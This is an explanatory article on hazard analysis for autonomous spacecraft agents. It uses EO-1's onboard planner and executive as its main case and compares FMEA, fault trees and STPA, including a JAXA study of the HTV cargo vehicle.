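# Safety analysis of autonomous spacecraft agents: listing hazards and tying them to constraints before flight

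## What is an autonomous spacecraft agent, and what counts as a hazard?

An autonomous spacecraft agent is onboard software that decides what a spacecraft does next and issues the commands itself, without a person on the ground approving each one. In the NASA survey *Multi-Agent Swarm State of the Art Report*, Adams, Smith and colleagues (2026) use the term for anything "able to make complex, important decisions independent from external control", and model its behaviour as a loop of sensing, thinking and acting. NASA's Remote Agent ran for a few days on the Deep Space One probe in 1999, and a later agent ran the Earth-imaging satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) for years. Because nobody checks each command, engineers have to work out before flight which commands could damage the spacecraft and what will stop them.

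### How a spacecraft is usually run

Most spacecraft carry out instructions that people have written in advance. NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes how a team on the ground builds a sequence of activities covering several days and sends it to the spacecraft. The spacecraft collects data and sends all of it down, and the team analyses it before writing the next sequence. For the EO-1 satellite, planners normally chose each scene 7 to 14 days before the satellite passed over it. Operators then turned the choice into low-level commands, which took a lot of labour and expert knowledge, and they made last-minute changes only in extreme circumstances. NASA likewise describes mission engineers as planning days or weeks ahead with very limited information.

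A satellite in low orbit is also out of touch for most of the day. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, gives eight ten-minute ground contacts a day as typical, while NASA JPL gives about five a day for EO-1. Even with eight contacts, the satellite is on its own for more than 22 hours a day. Controllers of some deep-space missions make contact once a week or once every several weeks.

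The contacts also return only part of the information about what happened on board. Telemetry, the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends about its own condition, competes for storage and radio time with everything else on board. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes an agent whose planning software had its activity reported in packets of at most 248 bytes. Recorded data took about a day to become available. The packet showed which change the planner had made to its plan, but had no room for the alternatives the planner had considered. An operator had to request log files separately to see those.

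An autonomous spacecraft agent uses its observations to decide on board what to do next, without waiting for instructions from the ground. Chien and colleagues describe a typical case in which a satellite monitors the volcano Mount Etna. The ground team supplies a list of targets, and the agent plans and takes an image of Etna. Onboard software then searches the image for fresh lava. If it finds some, the agent plans another observation on a later pass. Otherwise, the satellite does not send the image down. NASA JPL reports that this cut the time needed to react to an event from several days to several hours. According to Tech Briefs, the onboard part, from analysis to response, took about an hour.

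The gain in speed removes a check that engineers used to rely on. With a sequence built on the ground, they can run the actual commands through a test replica of the spacecraft before sending them up, which Cichy and colleagues describe as the usual requirement. An agent generates its commands in response to conditions in orbit, so what engineers can review beforehand is the rules and descriptions it will use to generate them.

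### Earth Observing-1 and its experiment

NASA launched EO-1 on 21 November 2000 into a 705 km orbit to test new land-imaging instruments. The two that matter for the safety analysis are Hyperion, which records 220 spectral bands at a resolution of 30 metres, and the Advanced Land Imager (ALI). Both sit behind covers that open for imaging. EO-1 finished its one-year primary mission and began an extended mission in January 2002. It received an agent only during the extended mission. The engineers who reviewed the agent's description of the satellite therefore had about three years of experience operating EO-1, which a team preparing a new spacecraft would lack.

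The agent was the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment. According to Cichy and colleagues, its team handed over control in the following steps. In March 2003 the satellite, EO-1, ran cloud-detection software on board but did not act on the result. In May the team verified the path by which the agent's commands would reach the satellite. In July EO-1 carried out plans that the planning software had produced on the ground. The agent commanded a calibration image in October and its first science observation in January 2004, on 8 January according to NASA JPL's test log. On 17 March, according to the same log, the agent changed targets based on its own analysis for the first time, when it checked an image of the Great Sand Dunes for cloud and re-aimed at Port-au-Prince.

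The agent began as a demonstration, but the mission adopted it as its primary operations system in November 2004 and used it around the clock from January 2005. By August 2005 it had collected more than 3,000 further images. The mission's yearly operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and NASA JPL credits the agent with about half of the saving. NASA retired the satellite in 2017.

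EO-1 is the best documented case because its team published a sample of its hazard analysis, parts of the agent's models, its test design and its failures in flight. It is no longer the state of the art. In December 2025, *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reported the first AI-based controller to steer a satellite's orientation in orbit. In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled one of its satellites. JPL and the company Loft Orbital have put Google's Gemma 3, a small general-purpose model, on the satellite YAM-9, where operators can ask it in ordinary language to look for bridges or floods. *Супутник уперше сам зрозумів, що бачить із космосу*, a Ukrainian report from 24 Канал, counts two sessions in orbit so far.

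Routine practice lags well behind these demonstrations. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, describes most of the AI now in space as solving single problems, such as choosing laser targets for a Mars rover. Adams and colleagues found that very few swarms of cooperating autonomous spacecraft have flown. For HelioSwarm, a multi-spacecraft mission that NASA is planning, operators will still compute every spacecraft's plan in advance.

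### Three layers and a switch

The software on EO-1 has three layers, and each works on its own timescale.

The top layer is the planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). It works on a timescale of tens of minutes and schedules whole activities, such as an observation or a downlink, each of which may take tens or hundreds of commands. CASPER uses a model to project the satellite's future state. If two planned observations would together draw more power than the satellite will have at that moment, CASPER detects a conflict and changes the plan, for example by deleting one of them. It repeats this until no conflicts remain. Chien and colleagues calculated that a week planned in full detail would need about 224 MB of memory, but CASPER could use only 32 MB, so it kept the week in outline and filled in the detail about six hours ahead.

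The executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), sits below CASPER and works on a timescale of seconds. It uses scripts to expand each planned activity into individual commands, and rules to monitor the satellite's current state. Before issuing a command, SCL checks that the satellite is in the condition the command requires. Afterwards, it checks that the command arrived and, later, that it had the expected effect. SCL tracks the current state in more detail than CASPER does, but it generally does not predict future states, so CASPER has to catch a plan that is safe now but would become dangerous in three hours.

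The bottom layer is the flight software, which ran the satellite before the agent existed. It steers the satellite, switches equipment on and off, and executes commands. Commands from the agent and from the ground arrive in the same form, and the software treats them identically, so every protection the original engineers built against mistaken human commands also applies to the agent's commands.

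Chien and colleagues give two reasons for the layered design. The first is that a control loop that must react at once needs different code from a planner that can take half an hour. The second is that safety checks can be repeated across layers. The team wrote the satellite's safety limits into as many layers as it could, so SCL checks CASPER's activities and the flight software checks SCL's commands.

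People on the ground still made some decisions. Analysts calculated when each target would come into view and how the satellite should point at it, then sent up the results as a table. Operators also managed the momentum of the satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it, because EO-1 has only three, and the job would have been simpler with four.

All of the agent's commands pass through the Autonomy Flight Software Bridge, which translates a specified set of messages from the agent into flight software commands. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) explain in *Safe Agents in Space* that an instruction to the bridge can block the agent's commands, which have no other path, or shut down part or all of the agent. The bridge also reports in telemetry whether the path is open. Operators can send live instructions to the satellite only during a contact, so between contacts it depends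 on protections already on board.

The agent also has a processor almost to itself. EO-1 carries two identical computers, one for commanding the satellite and one for its data recorder, and the agent runs on the recorder's. If the agent crashes or hangs, the main computer keeps working. NASA JPL notes that the agent can affect the main computer only through the commands it sends. The separation therefore doesn't protect against a well-formed but wrong command, which is the kind of failure a hazard analysis has to address.

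### Hazards, causes and safeguards

Suppose one of EO-1's instruments points at the sun with its cover open. Sunlight can damage an instrument built to look at the much dimmer Earth. We can use this case to define the terms that safety engineers use.

A **hazard** is a state of the spacecraft that can lead to damage or loss, whether or not any damage has happened yet. One example is an instrument facing the sun with its cover open.

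A **cause** is an event or error that brings about the hazard, and one hazard can have many causes. For example, the planner might schedule a turn while the cover is open, an operator might send a faulty sequence, the cover might stick, or a sensor might report that the cover is closed when it is not. Distinguishing the hazard from its causes is useful because a measure that addresses one cause leaves the others in place; fixing the planner, for example, would not prevent the cover from sticking.

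A **safeguard** is anything that prevents a hazard or limits its harm. It can be a procedure that people follow, such as checking the satellite's orientation for every period when a cover is open. It can also be a rule in the agent's software or an automatic response in the flight software. The EO-1 team listed its safeguards in a table beside the risks they control.

A **constraint** is a condition that a plan or command must satisfy. It may concern time, the use of a resource such as power, or the state of the equipment. The sun-pointing case has a constraint on state, because the satellite may turn away from the Earth only while the covers are closed. Many constraints are safeguards, but some only protect the mission's work. For example, a downlink must fit within the time that the ground station can receive the satellite's signal, and a plan that breaks this rule mainly loses data.

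**Fault protection** is the part of the flight software that guards against dangerous commands and states. According to Cichy and colleagues, it rejects commands that would endanger the spacecraft, whatever their source, and when it detects a hazardous state, it runs a fixed sequence of commands to get the spacecraft out of it. If a sequence begins to turn the instruments towards the sun, fault protection aborts the turn. If commands would drain the power to an unsafe level, it switches off non-essential equipment, including the science instruments, and turns the satellite so its solar panels collect as much sunlight as possible.

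Such a response can leave the satellite in **safe mode**, a stable state of low activity in which it waits for people on the ground to find out what went wrong and restore normal service. Safe mode protects the spacecraft, but observations normally stop and recovery can take days or weeks.

The EO-1 engineers wanted the agent never to command the satellite into a hazard, even where they believed that fault protection would step in. They intended fault protection to cover every potentially hazardous situation, but they did not regard it as foolproof. On that view, a dangerous command is a failure of the agent even if the flight software blocks it.

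### What the EO-1 team meant by safety

Tran and colleagues define agent safety as "ensuring the health and continued operation of the spacecraft". This usefully narrow definition leaves out whether the agent picks interesting targets or makes good use of the satellite's time. It includes continued operation, so on a strict reading, an agent that kept sending a healthy satellite into safe mode would be unsafe.

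The team also distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable failures. Cichy and colleagues call a missed image unfortunate but tolerable, whereas endangering EO-1 was not. The experiment had little time and money for testing, so the team used this distinction to set priorities early on. It focused on whether the agent acted safely, and gave second place to whether the agent achieved everything asked of it. This was a reasonable trade because the satellite had cost more than $100 million and a day's work could usually be repeated on a later pass.

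When the agent is in doubt, withholding a command is usually safe. If a check fails before an observation, the agent can skip the observation and lose only an image. But Hyperion warms up for as long as it is in use, and a cover opened for an image has to close again before the satellite turns. Once the agent has switched on an instrument or opened a cover, failing to switch it off or close it is dangerous, so a list of hazards has to include what the agent might fail to do.

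## How do engineers list hazards before the agent flies?

The EO-1 team first worked out which activities and commands the agent needed, collected the existing rules for them, and then asked specialists how those commands could harm the satellite. Many space projects also follow a written standard and use formal methods, such as FMEA, fault trees and STPA, which give specialists a set procedure for finding hazards.

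### What the EO-1 team did

According to Cichy and colleagues, the team repeated the process each time it gave the agent a new kind of goal. The goals progressed from simple ones, such as calibrating an instrument, to combinations of activities, including observations, downlinks and turns. For each goal, the team read operations documents and engineering reports and studied past observations to list the commands the goal needed. The records showed, for example, that EO-1 calibrates its instruments before and after each image, and that a science request usually involves both Hyperion and ALI. If a command is missing from this list, nobody will examine its hazards in the later steps.

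The team then looked for constraints on those activities in three kinds of document:

- The formal operations document gave limits for each instrument. For thermal reasons, Hyperion must not stay on for longer than 19 minutes, or ALI for longer than 60.
- Spreadsheets from the operations team gave the timing between activities. They often set the start of a downlink relative to the moment when the ground station picks up the satellite's signal or loses it.
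- The fault protection documents listed EO-1's fault monitors, which typically compare a measured value with a threshold.

The team reasoned that acceptable operations should never trigger a fault monitor, so each monitor's threshold indicated a limit that the agent's plans had to respect. This method took little effort and identified the hazards that the satellite's original designers had worried about, but not any they had missed.

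To find constraints missing from the documents, the team had CASPER plan some past science requests and compared its plans with the sequences the ground team had sent. If CASPER put two commands in a different order, the team might have overlooked a constraint on one of them. Tran and colleagues report that operations staff from several areas, including guidance and instrument operations, reviewed these comparisons. The method finds only constraints that affected past sequences. For example, if operators had always switched Hyperion off after ten minutes, their sequences would not have shown a 19-minute limit.

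The team also held tabletop reviews, in which spacecraft engineers and operators checked the agent's models for wrong parameters and assumptions. Cichy and colleagues place these reviews before the comparison of sequences and Tran and colleagues place them after, but both describe repeated rounds of work, so the order probably mattered little.

The hazard list came from a separate safety review. Experts in each subsystem, such as power, guidance, the data recorder and Hyperion, studied a description of the agent and the commands it could issue, then listed ways the agent could endanger the satellite. For each hazard, they proposed safeguards in the operating procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. The team recorded the results in its hazard table and later based its safety tests on that table.

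According to Tran and colleagues, the team implemented every proposed safeguard that it could build with reasonable effort, and scheduled each one for testing. With this rule, the team did not have to argue about which single safeguard was good enough. But "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and the rule does not cover a hazard whose only good safeguard would take too much effort to build.

A review divided by subsystem could also miss hazards that arise between subsystems. The EO-1 review caught at least one such hazard, the exposure of an instrument to the sun, which requires both an open cover and a turn of the whole satellite.

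### Formal procedures in Europe and at NASA

European projects have a written procedure for this work. ECSS's *Space product assurance Hazard analysis* (2008), also known as ECSS-Q-ST-40-02C, comes from a partnership of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. It divides hazard analysis into four steps, which contain nine tasks:

1. Define the scope of the analysis, the design under study, the severity scale and the criteria for accepting a hazard.
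2. Identify the hazards and classify them by the severity of their consequences.
3. Decide which hazards are acceptable and reduce the others.
4. Track the hazards, report on them and formally accept those that remain.

The team repeats the cycle as the design develops. The standard's example severity scale has four categories: catastrophic (loss of life or of the whole system), critical (major damage to a flight system), marginal and negligible. A ruined Hyperion would probably count as critical.

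Analysts start identifying hazards with a hazard matrix, which has a row for each generic hazard and a column for each subsystem. In the standard's example for work on the ground, they mark the propulsion system for high pressure, toxicity and flammability, the instruments for toxicity, and the communications system for none of the hazards. For Hyperion in orbit, an analyst would mark high temperature. The standard's list of generic hazards includes temperature, voltage, noise and space debris. It has no entry for a wrong command, so analysts add an agent's mistake later, as a cause.

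Analysts next write scenarios that each trace a chain of events from a cause to a consequence. They record the signs that could reveal the problem, how long the chain takes, and how much of that time is left for a response. In the standard's example of a crewed module, debris that ruptures the shell destroys the module within a second, which leaves no time to react, while a leak takes three minutes, which gives the crew some time.

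By the same reasoning, Hyperion needs a safeguard on board. With eight ten-minute contacts a day, the gap between contacts averages 170 minutes, about nine times the 19-minute limit, so operators would usually learn of the problem too late.

Analysts next group the scenarios by the hazard they start from, and again by the consequence they end in, then check each group for missing scenarios.

ECSS also ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Removing it is best, followed by replacing it with a weaker hazard of the same kind, and then controlling it. Among controls, preventing the cause comes first, then interrupting the chain of events, then limiting the damage, and finally procedures for people. The EO-1 team could not realistically redesign an instrument already in orbit, so it had to rely on controls.

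Engineers record the results in a risk register, with a sheet for each hazard. The sheet gives the scenario, a severity S, a likelihood L and a risk index R = S × L. It also records whether the project accepts the risk or reduces it, what measures will reduce it, and how engineers will verify that those measures work. Under this procedure, the project must submit any remaining hazard for formal acceptance, which the "reasonable effort" rule alone does not require.

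*NASA Software Engineering Requirements*, NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), is in effect from 8 March 2022 to 8 March 2027 and is mandatory for NASA employees. It requires configuration management, which means controlling the versions of every software item throughout a project. This matters for a hazard list because the experts' conclusions apply to the version of the agent they reviewed.

*Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, by Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, describes the hazard review for Japan's HTV, an uncrewed vehicle that carried cargo to the International Space Station. To meet NASA's safety requirements, the Japanese space agency JAXA analysed the vehicle's hazards with fault trees and wrote up the results in a Hazard Report. NASA's Safety Review Board then examined the causes of each hazard, the control for each cause, and how each control was designed and verified. The two agencies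 also analysed the hazards of operating the station and the HTV together, and used the results to write flight rules for their operators.

### FMEA: starting from a broken part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a component and works up to the effects of its failure. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz et al., 2019) describes the use of FMEA on Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere and is often out of contact while there. For each component, the analyst lists its function, the ways it could fail and the likely causes. The analyst then traces each failure's effect on the component, the subsystem and the mission, always assuming the worst case, and rates its severity.

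Suppose an analyst applies this to the switch that powers Hyperion. One line of the FMEA might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Power switch; turns Hyperion on and off |
| Failure mode | Stays closed after a turn-off command |
| Possible causes | Worn contact; radiation damage to the electronics |
| Phase | Observation |
| Effect on the item | The switch keeps supplying power |
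| Effect on the instrument | Hyperion passes 19 minutes and overheats |
| Effect on the mission | EO-1 permanently loses Hyperion's images |
| Severity | Significant, or critical if enough objectives depend on Hyperion |

The severity entry follows the Parker Solar Probe scale, on which a failure is critical if it could cause the loss of three or more mission objectives and significant if it could cause the loss of any. The European scale would rate the same failure by the damage to the hardware.

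The Parker scale also has a special mark for the failure of a safety monitor that could let a catastrophic or critical hazard go unnoticed. Such a failure is easy to overlook because a broken monitor has no effect until a hazard occurs.

Jones and colleagues added columns for whether the spacecraft or the ground could detect each failure, how quickly, and what either could do about it. They also considered what would happen if a working component never received the input it expected. This is useful for an agent because Hyperion would also overheat if nobody sent the turn-off command. They then worked backwards from the effects to check whether their list of causes was complete.

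An FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses combinations of failures, whether they share a cause or merely coincide. Morris and Massie, in *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, argue that FMEA is unsuitable for finding system hazards because it assumes that a component receives correct inputs, works in the right environment and is unaffected by human error.

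An agent can easily break the first of those assumptions. If CASPER schedules the turn-off for minute 25, Hyperion will overheat even though the power switch works. FMEA can cover software too, so analysts can add a line for the planner, but "produces a wrong plan" is such a broad failure mode that they would still have to work out which wrong plans are dangerous.

### Fault trees: starting from the unwanted event

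A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, lists what could cause it, and then does the same for each cause. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst stops at events that are simple enough to test or assign a probability to.

For Hyperion, the top event T is that the instrument stays on for more than 19 minutes. EO-1 had more than one way to turn it off. The plan included a turn-off command, SCL had a rule that would send another if the instrument stayed on too long, and fault protection could shut it down. A simplified tree would therefore contain four events:

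- W: the power switch sticks closed, so no command can work.
- P: the planned turn-off does not arrive in time.
- E: the turn-off from SCL's rule does not arrive in time.
- F: fault protection does not shut the instrument down.

The tree then reduces to a short formula:

T = W OR (P AND E AND F)

Each event has its own branches. P could happen because CASPER left the turn-off command out of the plan or scheduled it too late, or because the command was lost in transit.

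The formula shows which combinations of causes are enough to produce the hazard. Here there are two: the stuck switch alone, or the failure of all three turn-offs. If the events are rare and independent, the probability of the top event is approximately

Pr(T) ≈ Pr(W) + Pr(P) × Pr(E) × Pr(F)

Suppose each turn-off fails once in 100 observations and the switch sticks once in 10,000. All three turn-offs would fail together once in a million observations, so the switch would account for about 99% of the risk. A fourth software check would barely reduce that risk, but a second switch in series could reduce it a great deal.

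The result assumes independence, which is doubtful here. The planned turn-off and the one from SCL's rule both pass through the software bridge, so a blocked bridge would stop both.

Assigning failure probabilities to software is also hard. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that software and people do not fail at random in the way such calculations require. A planner with a flawed model may produce the same bad plan every time it encounters the same situation. Engineers could count how often the flaw appears in a set of test cases, but the result would depend on which cases they chose.

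A fault tree also must start from an unwanted event, so Morris and Massie describe it as generally a way to analyse known hazards. They add that a skilled analyst can discover new problems while building one, especially if the branches include more than failures.

### STPA: starting from the commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because one component gave a command that was wrong for the situation. Leveson developed the four-step method at MIT, and it suits an autonomous agent because the agent's job is to issue commands.

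**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first lists the losses the project cannot accept, such as the loss of an instrument, and then the system states that could lead to each one. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, each describing the whole system rather than a part. For EO-1, a suitable hazard would be "the satellite heats an instrument beyond its thermal limit". Leaving the Hyperion instrument on for more than 19 minutes would be a more specific case of this hazard. The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a constraint: the satellite must keep its instruments within their thermal limits.

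Engineers draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. On EO-1, control runs from the operators through CASPER, SCL and the flight software to Hyperion. Measurements travel the other way, reaching SCL's database four times a second. Each controller acts on its own model of the satellite, which STPA calls its process model.

The analyst identifies **unsafe control actions** by considering four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The table shows these four ways for the two Hyperion commands, with overheating as the hazard.

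| Type | Turn Hyperion off | Turn Hyperion on |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | SCL sends no turn-off while Hyperion is on | No overheating, but EO-1 loses an image |
| Given when harmful | No overheating, but EO-1 may lose an image | SCL turns Hyperion on while it is still hot from the last observation |
| Wrong time or order | SCL sends the turn-off after 19 minutes, or before the turn-on | SCL turns Hyperion on so early that the observation runs past 19 minutes |
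| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single command | Applies if the analyst treats "keep Hyperion on" as one continuous action: it lasts more than 19 minutes |

Normally, some cells describe no hazard and others overlap. The table can also lead engineers to question the constraint itself. Two 15-minute observations a minute apart would each satisfy a 19-minute limit, but Hyperion might not have time to cool between them. An engineer would need to check whether the limit assumes the instrument starts cool.

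Each entry has to state the controller, the command, the type of error, the situation and the resulting hazard. The situation is essential because engineers would not include a command in the design if it were dangerous in every situation.

The last step is to **find the scenarios** that could lead to each unsafe action or keep a safe command from taking effect. SCL might not send the command to turn Hyperion off because its database wrongly shows that Hyperion is already off. Someone might have entered ALI's 60-minute limit for Hyperion by mistake. Or operators, perhaps worried about something else, might use the bridge to block the agent's commands during an observation, just after SCL has turned Hyperion on. The command to turn it off would then not get through, and Hyperion would depend on fault protection or a command from the ground.

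Nothing has broken in that last scenario, so an FMEA of the hardware would not list it. The operators may believe they are making the satellite safer. A fault tree could include the scenario, but only if the analyst thought of it. In STPA, the analyst asks what could stop each command from taking effect, and that question leads to this scenario.

Finding scenarios still depends on the analyst's skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of this step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Analysts can rank STPA's results by the size of the loss, but they need other methods to estimate how often a scenario will occur.

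### A comparison on a Japanese cargo vehicle

JAXA and MIT compared STPA with fault trees on the HTV. Ishimatsu and colleagues chose the capture phase, when the vehicle waits ten metres below the station for a crew member to catch it with the robotic arm. The crew first disables the HTV's thrusters, because the vehicle might otherwise treat the arm's touch as a disturbance and try to correct its position. They then have 99 seconds to catch it. If they run out of time, or the vehicle drifts out of the capture zone, they must reactivate it before it can hit the station.

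The team drew the control structure and applied the four types of unsafe control action to the main events of the capture, which gave eight kinds of hazardous behaviour. The team then chose one, a failure to reactivate a drifting HTV in time, and worked out its possible causes. It matched these causes with the branches of the fault tree that JAXA had already made for the same phase.

STPA found every cause in the fault tree, as well as others that were not there:

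| Found by both methods | Found by STPA only |
|---|---|
| Component failures on the station | Mistakes by the crew |
| Component failures on the HTV | A wrong belief by the crew about the HTV's state |
| A missing or wrong activation command | A delayed activation command |
| Changes in the HTV's state over time | Radio interference |
| A physical disturbance, such as a push from the arm | Missing, late or wrong data on position or elapsed time |
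| | Missing or wrong data on whether the HTV is active |
| | A missing or frozen camera view |
| | Wrong information from ground control |

Most of the additional causes concern information. For example, if the video froze, the crew might believe that the HTV was still in the capture zone after it had drifted out. An onboard agent faces the same problem when it acts on an outdated measurement. A later paper on the project, *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues, 2014), again reports that STPA found everything in the fault tree and more.

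The comparison shows that STPA can find causes that a professional fault tree omitted, but not that using STPA would have made the HTV safer. Ishimatsu and colleagues first state that the vehicle's design and operation already dealt with the additional causes, but write in their conclusion that this still needs confirming. They do not identify an uncontrolled hazard.

The 2010 comparison may also have favoured STPA. The researchers included STPA's inventor, and they applied the method to a finished vehicle whose fault tree JAXA had already built for a safety review, not for a comparison of methods. The comparison covered only one of the eight hazardous behaviours. It counted causes, which is a weak measure because an analyst can split one cause into several. The study also had no independent list of the true causes, so it could not identify any that both methods had missed.

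A better test would give two equally experienced teams the same amount of time to analyze the same system, one with a known accident that neither team had heard of. Leveson and Thomas write that in some evaluations where the analysts did not know about a past accident, only STPA found its cause. They also write that STPA took much less time and effort than the older methods. Such evidence would be stronger than the HTV result, but their handbook gives these claims only in summary, and Leveson and Thomas are the method's main advocates.

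JAXA has used the method since 2010 in independent assessments of software for the HTV and several satellites, according to JAXA slides published by IPA, a Japanese information-technology agency. The method complements older ones, because a team still needs FMEA to analyze the hardware, and fault trees to study combinations of failures.

### Generating the analyses from a design model

All three methods take a lot of work, and their results go out of date when the design changes. In August 2026, NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* described a way to automate part of this work. The company Qualtech Systems demonstrated it on an early design of the HelioSwarm mission, whose nine spacecraft will study the solar wind.

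The company first described HelioSwarm in SysML v2, a standard language for modelling a system's parts, connections and requirements. The model covered the main subsystems of the central spacecraft and its eight smaller companions, including power, propulsion, communications and attitude control. The company's software converted this design into a model of how the parts could fail and how the effects would spread. Mission designers used the failure model to generate fault trees and FMEAs that ranked the failures by how critical they were. The software also recommended design changes, such as better places for sensors.

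According to NASA, engineers often add fault management only after designing a spacecraft's normal operation. Separate teams may also keep separate models, which can produce inconsistent results. If engineers generate the analyses from the design model itself, they can update them after each change and compare designs while changes are still easy to make. NASA expects this could reduce costs and risks, but it gives no figures for time saved or accuracy and does not compare the results with analyses made by hand.

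The software can use only what the model contains. If engineers modelled EO-1 with Hyperion's power switch but without the 19-minute limit, the software could infer that a stuck switch would leave the instrument on, but not that the instrument would overheat. Nor could it find the blocked bridge unless someone had modelled both the operators' instruction and the turn-off command that the instruction would block. People still have to get such facts from operations documents or from the engineers who know each subsystem.

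## How does a hazard table tie a risk to constraints and commands?

A hazard review produces a list of dangers, but an agent can obey only limits on particular commands and states. A hazard table connects the two by setting out, for each risk, what every layer of the system does to control it. The EO-1 team published a sample covering two risks. This is a paraphrase of the version in Cichy and colleagues:

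| Layer | Instruments overheat because they stay on too long | Sunlight reaches the instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | For each turn-on command, find the turn-off command that follows and check that the gap is within the limit | Check which way the satellite points whenever the covers are open |
| CASPER (planner) | Expand each activity into a turn-on and a turn-off that are no further apart than the limit | Plan turns only for times when the covers are closed; otherwise the instruments point at the Earth |
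| SCL (executive) | Monitor how long the instrument has been on and send a turn-off if it is too long | Block any script that turns the satellite while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if it stays on too long | Put the satellite into safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

Whether four entries amount to four protections depends on what they share, such as a sensor or a command path.

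### The overheating column

The operations entry is a check on a list of commands. The commands must turn Hyperion off within 19 minutes of turning it on, and ALI within 60 minutes.

This check is most useful before the commands run, but that is rarely possible once the agent replans in orbit. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* describes how the team planned for this before the flight. At first, SCL's commands would go to the ground for inspection instead of to the satellite's equipment. Once the agent had full control, staff would check telemetry from commands it had already issued, so they could find a recurring error but not stop its first occurrence.

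When CASPER builds the plan, it guards against omitting the turn-off because its model defines an activity as including both the turn-on and the turn-off. SCL's rule and the flight software act while the instrument is running, so they would work even without a planned turn-off.

None of the four entries defines "on". In the starting state for Cichy and colleagues' tests, Hyperion's power is on, its imaging mode is idle and its cover is closed. If the 19 minutes began when the power came on, Hyperion could exceed its limit before the agent did anything. The 19 minutes presumably begin with a later command, such as the one that starts data collection, but the team did not publish which.

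The choice affects how close a normal run comes to the limit. An image takes about eight seconds, but calibration can take much longer. In *Hyperion Grating Imaging Spectrometer*, Carman (2000) suggested a calibration sequence with two lamps and four three-minute stages. If those 12 minutes count as "on", they use nearly two-thirds of Hyperion's limit.

### What happens when a turn-off command goes missing

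Suppose CASPER plans an 18-minute Hyperion run and the turn-off command never reaches the instrument. The operations check and CASPER both accept the plan, correctly, because 18 minutes is within the limit. The other layers then have 60 seconds to act:

1. At 18:00, SCL sends the planned turn-off, which goes missing.
2. SCL checks whether the command arrived. Tran and colleagues report that when a critical command fails, SCL typically sends it again. This retry is not in the hazard table, but it would be the first safeguard to act.
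3. If the retry also fails, SCL's rule on elapsed time sends another turn-off.
4. If Hyperion is still on at its limit, the flight software shuts it down.

Some commands may have no arrival check. NASA JPL reports that spacecraft data reached SCL at varying rates, so the team left out several checks on time-critical commands. If the check on the turn-off command was among those left out, SCL's rule on elapsed time would act next.

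That rule needs a margin. In flight, the instruments received commands to start collecting data several seconds after the agent issued them. If a turn-off command takes five seconds to arrive, a rule that acts at 19:00 leaves Hyperion on until 19:05. The rule would have to act by 18:55, or earlier to allow a retry. The team did not publish the threshold it used.

CASPER would probably be too slow to help. It can revise the plan when SCL reports an unexpected state, but its target for producing a plan was under 30 minutes. The same fault on ALI would leave 42 minutes, which might be enough.

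### Elapsed time and temperature

In the hazard table, the flight software shuts an instrument down if it has been on too long. Tran and colleagues also say that fault protection monitors Hyperion's temperature and shuts the instrument down when the temperature exceeds a maximum. Heat causes the damage, so the time limit works only if the instrument starts as cool as the engineers assumed.

Suppose a part warms by 1°C a minute and its maximum is 20°C above its usual starting temperature. A 19-minute timer would normally react when the part is 1°C below the maximum. If the part starts 5°C warmer, perhaps because another observation has just ended, it reaches the maximum after 15 minutes, and the timer would react too late. A temperature monitor would catch this problem, while the timer protects against a temperature sensor that is stuck at a low reading.

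Starting temperatures can also change for unrelated reasons. Before launch, engineers found that some of Hyperion's electronics added noise to its images between 5 and 32°C, so they changed the heater settings to keep those electronics warmer. Carman gives a predicted range of 32 to 41°C and an upper limit of 50°C, which leaves a margin of 9°C. The 19-minute limit may protect a different part, but an engineer who changes a heater setting still needs to know which time limits depended on the old setting.

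A monitor may also wait before it reacts. Carman notes that one of Hyperion's voltage readings had to stay outside its limit for 90 seconds before it counted as a violation. A similar delay on the temperature monitor would allow another 90 seconds of heating.

### The sun-exposure column

A normal observation avoids sun exposure through the order of its commands. The satellite turns towards the target with its covers closed, opens them, takes the image, closes them and turns back.

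CASPER enforces this order in the plan, and SCL checks the covers again just before a turn. In June 2005, according to NASA JPL, SCL detected open covers before a planned turn, closed them and let the turn go ahead.

CASPER's entry assumes that the instruments point at the Earth whenever the covers are open. *Spacecraft Bus*, a technical report on EO-1, describes two regular exceptions. The satellite turned its instruments towards the sun about once a week to calibrate them. It also swept them across the moon once a month in a series of turns and pauses.

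Hyperion's detectors never view the sun directly, even during solar calibration. Laser Focus World's *Hyperion provides information from on high* explains that sunlight reflects off a white screen into the instrument. Carman shows a cover with a separate position for solar calibration, but the hazard table mentions only open and closed covers. If the calibration position counts as open, fault protection should interrupt every solar calibration. If it counts as closed, CASPER and SCL would allow any turn in that position.

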